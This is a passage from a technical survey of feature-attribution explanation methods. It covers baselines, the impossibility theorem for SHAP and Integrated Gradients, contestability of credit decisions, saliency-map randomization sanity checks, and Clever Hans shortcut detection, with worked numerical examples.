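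The evidence mostly indicates that the methods measure different things, and that the failure lies in presenting their results as interchangeable. Conflicts between methods that use different comparisons can still reveal something about the model. In the saturation example, the gradient is 0.034 and the Integrated Gradients score is 0.993, which shows that the function has flattened out. For a linear model with the same baseline, the two numbers would have been equal. Counting only conflicts between methods that make the same comparison would also leave very little disagreement to study, because two methods that share all these choices are nearly the same method.

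Sarpong and Commey propose a sensible order of checks, along with a checklist for reporting the choices. The first check is whether both methods explain the same output and use the same units as features, since a class probability and the raw score behind it can give different attributions. The second compares value functions and baselines, and the third reruns each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error. A conflict counts as real only if it remains after all these checks.

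### What several baselines reveal, and why agreement is not proof

Recomputing an attribution under several baselines shows, with little computation, how much it depends on the comparison. In the loan example, an auditor who had seen only the debt score of 0 would learn from the scores of +4 and −2 that the model does use debt. If a feature keeps its sign and rank under every plausible baseline, the conclusion at least does not depend on which one the analyst picked. If a feature scores 0 even under baselines that differ from the input in that feature, the model is less likely to be using it, although contributions can still cancel along the path.

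The check cannot detect an error that all the baselines share. For example, if every baseline lies far from real data, every path crosses regions where the model extrapolates. The check also does not help with conditional Shapley values, which average over the data and have no single baseline to swap. In the example with f = x₁, they give the unused feature half the credit for every possible input.

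Agreement between methods has the same weakness. Two programs that compute conditional values would both assign ½ to x₂. On the saturated function at x = 1, the gradient is 0.034 and SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives about 0.038. Someone who used one to confirm the other would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Somani and Prasad treat agreement as a sign of stability, not as ground truth, though they also suggest that a region that diverse methods highlight is probably meaningful. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the methods' assumptions differ.

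Developers can also train a model to make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the training objective, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. This may be useful to a team that wants one consistent explanation, but it produces a different model, and agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

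A better test compares attribution scores with measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for features inside a language model, by editing them and recording what happened. Most associations between SHAP scores and measured effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Scores for single inputs predicted the direction of an effect better than overall averages did, but they did not predict its size any better.

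Measuring faithfulness also requires choosing a comparison. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three established measures. One checks how well the scores predict the effect of small changes, another whether the top features alone preserve the prediction, and the third whether removing those features destroys it. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

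Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of baseline. Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. One bank has proposed choosing these reasons using Shapley values computed against a baseline. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules for such notices support some parts of that procedure but leave others open.

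## Whether an attribution tells how the model would respond to a change

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the prediction. In the loan model, the applicant's debt of 1 scored +4 because the applicant owed less than the reference applicant, who owed 3, yet one more unit of debt would lower the prediction by 2. A rejected applicant who sees a positive score beside a feature will probably conclude, mistakenly in this case, that more of that feature would help.

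For a linear model, a reader who knows the baseline can still work out how the model would respond to a change in a feature, as long as the feature's value differs from the baseline. The score is the feature's weight times that difference, so dividing the score by the difference gives the weight, here 4/(1 − 3) = −2. No such calculation works for nonlinear models in general. The impossibility theorem that Sarpong and Commey cite is from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It states that if the model can be flexible enough, no way of interpreting a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score is guaranteed to predict the model's response to a change better than guessing.

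People do draw such conclusions from scores, including scores of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, their measure of how well the treatment worked. That reasoning fails for the four-cell model in the previous section, where x₁ scored 0 at the input (1, 1) although changing x₁ from 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

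### What the theorem assumes

The user wants to know how f behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value and the others stay put. The theorem has four premises:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
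- **A baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood.** Some baseline values of the feature lie more than δ away from its present value. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
- **A rich model class.** Whatever behaviours the user wants to tell apart inside the neighbourhood, the class contains models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

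Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. For SHAP, the proof uses the interventional definition; Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional definition but leave it to future work. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also requires a feature with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover a criterion that is either on or off. The four-cell model shows that a zero can mislead in that case too.

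To say what "no better than guessing" means, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of a score like a medical test. The null hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative that raising it lowers the output. A test h takes the scores φ and returns the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis. Its quality depends on two numbers:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) among models for which the null hypothesis is true

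sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) among models for which the alternative is true

A perfect test has 1 for both. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ and ½, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Guessing always produces two numbers that add up to 1, and the theorem says that no test based on the scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### Why the proof works

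The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. In a one-feature example, the input is 1, the neighbourhood runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and the baseline is 3. Inside the neighbourhood, model A returns x and model B returns 2 − x, so A rises and B falls as x increases. Both predict 1 for this input. Beyond the neighbourhood, both fall in a straight line to −1 at the baseline, A from 1.5 and B from 0.5. Completeness requires the score to equal the prediction at the input minus the prediction at the baseline, which is 1 − (−1) = 2 for both models.

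A user who sees the score of 2 has to treat the models alike. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability t, the specificity is at most 1 − t because of A and the sensitivity is at most t because of B, so their sum is at most 1. Knowing the prediction would not help, since both models give the same one.

The general proof does this for any pair of behaviours and any target score. It adjusts the slope outside the neighbourhood until the average output over the baseline reaches the value the target requires. Linearity allows this to be done one feature at a time. The same construction also produces models that are identical near the input but receive different scores, so different scores do not imply different local behaviour either.

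### A parabola whose score has the wrong sign

Even in a simple model, a feature's attribution can have the opposite sign to the model's slope. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8 equally likely. The prediction is 0. The function returns −0.16 and 1.44 at the two baseline values, which average 0.64, so the only feature scores 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. But the slope, 2x − 1, is +1. A user who wants a higher output and follows the attribution's sign would lower x. Lowering x to 0.9 gives −0.09, while raising it to 1.1 gives 0.11.

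The score is negative because the function falls until x = 0.5 and then rises, and its value is high at the baseline of −0.8. If 0.8 were the only baseline, the score would be +0.16.

This function belongs to the family ax² − x, which is too simple for the theorem to cover. Bilodeau and colleagues draw a from a standard normal distribution and prove that, for suitable baselines that average 0, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. With the baseline above, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs conflict when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens in 31% of draws. The score is therefore more reliable than random guessing, but the gradient would always give the correct direction.

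Changing the population data can flip the sign of a feature's Shapley value even when the model and the person stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4, where the slope for x₂ is −8. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the person's Shapley value for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is 28 − 16 = +12. In the second population, the person's x₂ is low compared with others, which counts in their favour, but raising it would still lower the prediction.

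### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the usual way. They used five tabular data sets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples per network.

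To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For the task of advising what to change, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down. For the task of finding spurious features, they checked whether the output reacted to the feature at all, which they judged by whether it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to predict the answers from the attributions, using the signed score for advice and its absolute size for spurious features, with 40 different cut-offs.

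SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance in some cases and no better in others. On image data, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be quite simple, in which case the slope at a point would predict the effect of a larger change well.

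The image results are the weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, and a small change to one pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output much. People who look at a heatmap care about regions. SHAP was at a further disadvantage because the software estimated its image scores by hiding whole groups of pixels.

In the advice task on tabular data, the researchers compared the raw score with a cut-off without dividing it by the feature's distance from the baseline. When the baseline is the average, even a linear model with positive weights gives a negative score to a feature below its average, so a test based on signs would fail about half the time. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value lies below the minimum. The experiments therefore show that the usual reading of these scores is unreliable,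 but not that a better reading would fail on the same networks. The theorem is stronger in this respect because it covers tests that use the input and the baseline in any way.

Bilodeau and colleagues used the version of LIME that makes small changes to feature values, so their results may not apply to the version that replaces those values with a baseline.

### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are defined by the worst case, so one unfavorable pair of models is enough to establish the bound. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary significance tests are also judged by their worst case, and that uncountably many pairs would establish the bound. However, the number of possible pairs is weak evidence of how often training produces one, and the experiments are better evidence.

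Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how simple a model must be for an explanation to be informative. They represent what the user already knows about the model as a class of possible models. An explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions for other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is informative for decision trees of small depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative for differentiable functions with low slopes and curvature, but not for differentiable functions in general.

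This is a weak requirement, because an explanation can rule out a few possible predictions without telling an applicant which way to change a feature. The negative results are therefore more informative than the positive ones, although they cover only tabular data. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users extra information with an explanation, such as how stable the model is. So the claim that trained networks behave better than the theorem's worst case can support using attributions, but someone has to check it for the network in question.

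The same caution applies to gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient can perfectly distinguish a flat response from a marked one if the neighbourhood is small enough. How small depends on the model, because a function can have a slope of 0 at the input and rise steeply right beside it. Without a limit on curvature, a user cannot tell whether a change of 10% is small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail when only steepness is limited, as they do for models A and B above, which never change by more than 5/3 per unit.

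Another objection is that attributions were never meant to predict the effect of changes. The parabola's −0.64 is correct as a comparison with the baseline. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes a table that summarises SHAP scores across a data set. The table reports a feature's importance and direction separately, and marks the direction as ambiguous when the evidence for it is weak. A feature can matter a great deal and have no stable direction, for example if both high and low values raise the output. This defence works for users who want to know how a prediction compares with others, but accepting it means that the scores should not be presented as advice.

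Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, trace the problem to the axioms of completeness and linearity, together with the rule that a feature the model ignores scores 0. They show that, for a smooth model, any method that obeys these axioms gives each feature a score equal to the model's slope with respect to that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. This indicates that dividing the score by the distance is a reasonable repair only when the curvature is low.

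Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop completeness. They first choose scores for models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Since sums of these models can approximate any continuous model, linearity then determines the scores for continuous models too. One natural choice is to score a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range.

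Dropping completeness removes a premise of the theorem, but the new scores don't necessarily show how the model would respond to a change. For the parabola, the choice just described gives a score of f(1) = 0, which indicates no direction. In this framework, every attribution is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and the user chooses the weights. Weights of +5 on the output at 1.1 and −5 on the output at 0.9 would give 5 × 0.11 + 5 × 0.09 = 1, the correct slope. The framework therefore allows a score that shows how the model would respond, but only a user already looking for that information would choose those weights.

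### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then run the model on enough altered inputs to find out. For the parabola, two extra evaluations, at 0.9 and 1.1, are enough to show whether to raise or lower the input.

This can take far fewer model evaluations than an attribution. In the experiments, getting the right answers took 20 evaluations per feature, or about 200 for a table with ten features. The SHAP scores were near chance, and they were averaged over 100 background examples and 500 subsets of features, or as many as 50,000 evaluations per explanation.

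The cost rises steeply when features may act together. Suppose a user wants to know whether a watermark of ten pixels affects a model. More precisely, the question is whether changing the pixels by up to δ = 0.05 can move the output by ε = 0.01. Suppose also that the output never changes faster than the largest change in any pixel, a limit of L = 1. The user tries n random combinations and concludes that the watermark matters if any of them moves the output. This never raises a false alarm. For p features, Bilodeau and colleagues put the probability of detecting a real effect at

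1 − (1 − (2ε/Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

With one pixel, five evaluations are enough for a probability above 90%. Ten pixels require about 22,000 evaluations, and twenty require about 210 million. In the worst case, provably no other way of choosing the queries does much better.

The formula somewhat overstates the chance that random search will find the effect, because it holds only if the combinations that reveal the effect lie entirely inside the region searched. If the output moves only when all ten pixels are near their limits, random search will miss the effect far more often. A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values per pixel, every combination is close enough to a query that 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations show with certainty whether the effect exists.

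The calculation needs the value of L, which developers rarely know for a trained network. Without it, a series of unchanged outputs proves little. The answer also covers only the change that the user specified. Raising income while keeping every other entry on the form the same may produce an applicant unlike any in the data, and the model's response to such an applicant may not be the one that matters.

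### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Someone who has been turned down may care less about what to change than about whether the decision was a mistake. In November 2026, SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reported that three researchers in Germany had shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot, by their mathematical nature, settle this. The research is by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, and what they prove is narrower. Their theorems cover three methods:

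- LIME
- counterfactual explanations, which present a similar case that would have received the other decision
- Anchors, which give a rule on a few features that nearly always preserves the decision nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues mention Shapley values only in passing. They argue in a footnote that one variant would do even worse, because it depends on predictions for cases far from the person's own. They believe their main claim would extend to other methods, but they have not proved it.

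The researchers count a decision as correct if it matches what the person's features warrant, given the true probabilities and the lender's own threshold. An explanation can raise suspicion by contradicting common sense. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight, though it seems absurd that asking for more money should help. The example is extreme because the researchers picked the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was also poor, with 68% accuracy on data in which 70% of the cases are good risks.

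Even so, the absurdity does not show that this applicant deserved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the common-sense rule is right and LIME fits the model well enough, a LIME weight that contradicts the rule implies a wrong probability somewhere near the applicant. That error need not affect the decision on the applicant. Suppose the true probability of repayment is x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. At x = 0.6, LIME correctly gives the model's slope as −2, while the true probability has a slope of +1. The model's estimate of 0.8 is also wrong, but both it and the true 0.6 are above the threshold, so the approval is correct, as it is for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

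The same model shows why a counterfactual is not enough. An applicant at 0.2 is rejected with an estimate of 0.4, while one at 0.26 is approved with an estimate of 0.52. The two are nearly identical, so one of the decisions must be wrong, and it is the approval. The explanations in this example accurately describe how the model responds to a change, but they lack information about the world, so making them more faithful would not help. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

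Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, one of which is a mistake in the person's data. They recommend letting people see their data and query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs, so that someone whose income was recorded wrongly can check whether the true figure reverses the decision. This is also direct querying, but the person affected chooses the inputs. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar suggestion in a 2025 case about credit scoring. According to SmarterArticles, the court said it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

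Another kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as a student's drafts of an essay they are accused of not writing. The last kind is disagreement among equally good models. If a lender repeats its training procedure 100 times with different arbitrary choices, and 30 of the resulting models approve an applicant whom the other 70 reject, then a model picked at random has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about that applicant.

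That bound is the same whether the lender's own model sided with the 70 or with the 30, although the applicant has a much better case if only 30 models would have rejected them. If all 100 models share an error, the bound is zero. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but it does not show which decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would burden lenders, who would have to train and vet many models, risk exposing trade secrets and deal with evidence that applicants submit. They reply that without evidence from the lender, the right to contest a decision may mean little, and that if a lender cannot provide it, perhaps the decision should not be automated.

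## Whether the explanation depends on the model at all

An explanation of a model has to change when the model changes substantially. If the bank replaced the weights 3 and −2 in its loan model with random numbers, say −1 and 0.5, the gradient would change from (3, −2) to (−1, 0.5). A heatmap that looked the same before and after such a change could not show what the model had learned. Some popular methods fail in this way, which is a more basic problem than a badly chosen baseline or a misread score.

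*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of whether an explanation depends on the model. Researchers use them widely because neither requires knowing the correct explanation.

### The two randomization tests

The parameter test destroys what a trained network has learned, a little at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
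2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue downward, one layer or block of layers at a time, until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare every new heatmap with the original.

For Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 rounds. Adebayo and colleagues also tested small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and ran a variant that randomized a single layer and left the others intact.

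The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares heatmaps from two networks of the same design. One is trained on the correct labels. The other is trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, until it gets more than 95% of its training examples right. This second network has memorized its examples and can only guess on new ones. The paper argues that if diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations never had anything to do with how scans relate to diagnoses.

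They measured similarity in four ways. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in the two maps. Identical maps score 1 on all four, and a gradient map compared with pure noise averaged within 0.002 of zero.

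### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the picture much crisper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture by a Grad-CAM heatmap. In one demonstration, guided backpropagation produced practically the same picture for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with completely random weights.

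Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it sounds. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed near the top, alongside the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the weights in several blocks were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with those from the original model. When the signs of the scores were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

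An eight-pixel image shows how this can happen. Four pixels are black (value 0) and four are white (value 1). A linear model gives the white pixels weights of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and randomization changes these to 1, −2, 2 and −1. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores each white pixel by its weight and each black pixel 0. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0 with signs and 0.78 with absolute values. The maps share only the locations of the white pixels, which come from the image.

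An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model and no training data, so its output cannot explain a prediction. But Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A bird's outline consists of edges, so someone who sees the outline next to the prediction "bird" may well accept it as the reason for the prediction.

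Attribution maps for convolutional networks easily show edges. Adebayo and colleagues explained why, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so the derivative is the same throughout. At an edge some are on and some are off, so the derivative differs and the edge is visible in the map. In this simple network, even the plain gradient shows edges, whether or not the filter has learned anything.

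### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. In a small example, a patch of two pixels, one white and one black, is written (1, 0). The four filters (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 1) and (2, −1) have activations of 1, 1, 2 and 2 on this patch. The ReLU switches off only filters with negative activations, so all four stay on.

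Suppose the patch is (1, 0). The score for "cat" adds the activations of filters (1, 2) and (1, −2) and subtracts those of (2, 1) and (2, −1), while the score for "dog" does the opposite. Cat gets −2 and dog gets 2. The gradients are also opposites, (−2, 0) for cat and (2, 0) for dog. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, which leaves (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0) for cat and (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (4, 0) for dog. After rescaling for display, both maps are (1, 0), the same as the patch.

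Randomizing the top layer could produce a score that adds the filters (1, 2) and (2, −1) and subtracts the other two. The gradient would then be (0, 2), entirely on the black pixel, while guided backpropagation would give (3, 1), still mostly on the white one.

With enough random filters, the parts that point sideways cancel and the map approaches the image for every class. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about 1,000 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. The small size of the filters matters a great deal. Guided backpropagation produced only noise in a network whose 4,096 hidden neurons each took the whole image as input. Even 70,000 such neurons, on a shrunken image, gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

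In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because learned filters respond to edges and other patterns, so flat areas are lost. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, this selection happens in the convolutional layers and is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues very slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

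### Why later layers stop mattering

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) identified a different reason why other rules that modify the backward pass fail. Unlike the formula given earlier, which keeps both signs, one popular version of LRP counts only positive contributions. It passes relevance down a layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. After several such multiplications, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started.

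Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to that neuron's neighbour. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, the split is (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. If it starts on the right neuron, the split after three layers is (0.496, 0.504). So if the left neuron represented "cat" and the right one "dog", their maps would be nearly identical three layers down. In the limit of many layers, the top layers can change only the overall scale or sign of the map, even though they determine which class the model predicts. Gradients are also computed by multiplying matrices, but those matrices contain negative entries, so different starting points can still lead to different maps.

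Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet images. For the rules that fail in this way, heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class had an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that influence, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

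Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change no matter how many layers were randomized. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The maps do change at that stage, as one would expect if early filters determine which parts of the image get through.

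In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give a single explanation for guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP and two related rules. All four rules discard terms that point away from a layer's activations, which brings the map closer to the input. Their theorem assumes less about the random weights than Nie and colleagues did, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. They conclude that such maps show the information a network uses and should not be read as scores for the pixels. The claim that the maps show what a network uses seems too strong, since by their own theorem an untrained network also produces a near-copy of the image.

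### Objections to the tests

A heatmap may also stay the same after a network's weights are randomized because the correct heatmap stays the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network responds to the digit because the rest of the picture is empty, and a trained network relies on it, so both heatmaps should highlight it. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they tend to have one object in the middle. The choice of task confounds the comparison, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

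Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which trained and random networks should respond to different things:

- **Half digits.** They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which ones were incomplete.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added rectangles or circles to some digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit.
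- **Pairs of photographs.** They joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time.

Guided backpropagation passed each time. In the espresso example, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the finding that later layers hardly matter, because a network trained on such pairs could learn to filter out baboons in its early layers. Comparing one network's maps for two of its classes would have been more informative. The evidence also consists of example maps, with no similarity scores.

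Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. The SSIM of two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of corresponding patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, so this factor nearly vanishes. A program that printed fresh noise on every request would get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, so they do well on this measure for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

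Their other objection is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one of two equally large groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other, a theorem in the paper gives about a 3% chance that random weights let the weak group outweigh a positive contribution from the strong one. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely alter the class scores, in which case a heatmap that changed completely would be wrong.

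Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between tests. They blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP mattered more to the prediction than those chosen by gradients or Integrated Gradients. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Objects have many edges, so blurring the patches with the most edges should lower many prediction scores, and a map can highlight those patches without using the layers that choose the class.

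They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization has any effect on the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and they acknowledge that the basic requirement still holds: an explanation must depend on the model.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their smooth version randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient methods scored worse with less noise in their maps, while the scores of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the original difference between methods.

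Their efficient version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy of the scores, roughly how evenly they spread over their range, and computes

(entropy after full randomization − entropy before) / entropy before

A program that printed noise would now score about 0, since the entropy of its output would not change. But a method could also score 0 if randomization moved every attribution value to a different pixel, even though its map would depend heavily on the model. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and data set, and no method was consistently best.

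### Which verdicts survive

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients has mostly been resolved in the method's favour. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of its inventors, showing that the method passes the parameter test if the scores keep their signs. This finding does not help users whose software displays only absolute values.

| Method | Verdict in 2018 | After the later work |
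|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Stands, though noise improves its score |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Stands, but SSIM gives it little support |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Mixed | Integrated Gradients passes if the scores keep their signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Stands for later layers and for the choice of class, but not for early layers or for every task |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Less certain, because the bug affected it |

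The case against guided backpropagation is the strongest because it no longer depends on the weight-randomization test that first exposed the problem. The mathematics explains the failure, and the panda experiment shows it in a fully trained network.

### Object detectors

The result of a randomization test can depend more on the model than on the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger et al., 2023) extended the tests to networks that draw a box around each object and name it. The study combined three detectors with four methods: guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and a smoothed version of each. On the detector EfficientDet-D0, all four methods scored 7 for sensitivity to the weights, the highest score in the study. On Faster R-CNN, an older design, guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients scored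 5.

The result for EfficientDet-D0 fits the theory well because that detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and becomes the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM with the originals.

There is less reason to trust the scores, because they rest on 15 images and on the researchers' visual judgement of traits such as texture. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging by eye. Padmanabhan and colleagues also write in their captions that Faster R-CNN fails the test, but conclude in the text that every method passes. Both descriptions are possible because the test has no agreed pass mark.

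### What a pass and a fail each show

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method for that network and task, provided that the network's outputs changed and the comparison kept the signs of the heatmap values. The test should therefore check the class scores as well as the heatmaps, and include images with more than one object. If the heatmap still does not change, it cannot help find faults in the layers that changed. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may be tolerable for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are enough to predict the disease. But the user must then know in advance that the later layers add nothing important, which the heatmap cannot show.

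Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model, not that the scores are right. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged, added a feature that merely correlated with its output, and found that LIME and SHAP were prone to crediting it.

A method can pass this test and still be wrong, as the loan model shows. The rule based on the absolute size of each contribution gave income 3 and debt 1, although debt lowered the prediction. With the random weights −1 and 0.5, the prediction is −1.5 and the rule gives income −1.2 and debt −0.3. Both scores have changed in sign and size, so the rule passes. But debt now raises the prediction by 0.5, so its score again has the wrong sign.

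## Whether an explanation would reveal a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Many people compute attributions mainly to find shortcuts. The best-known success comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the older design.

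Despite these similar scores, LRP heatmaps showed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance on a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

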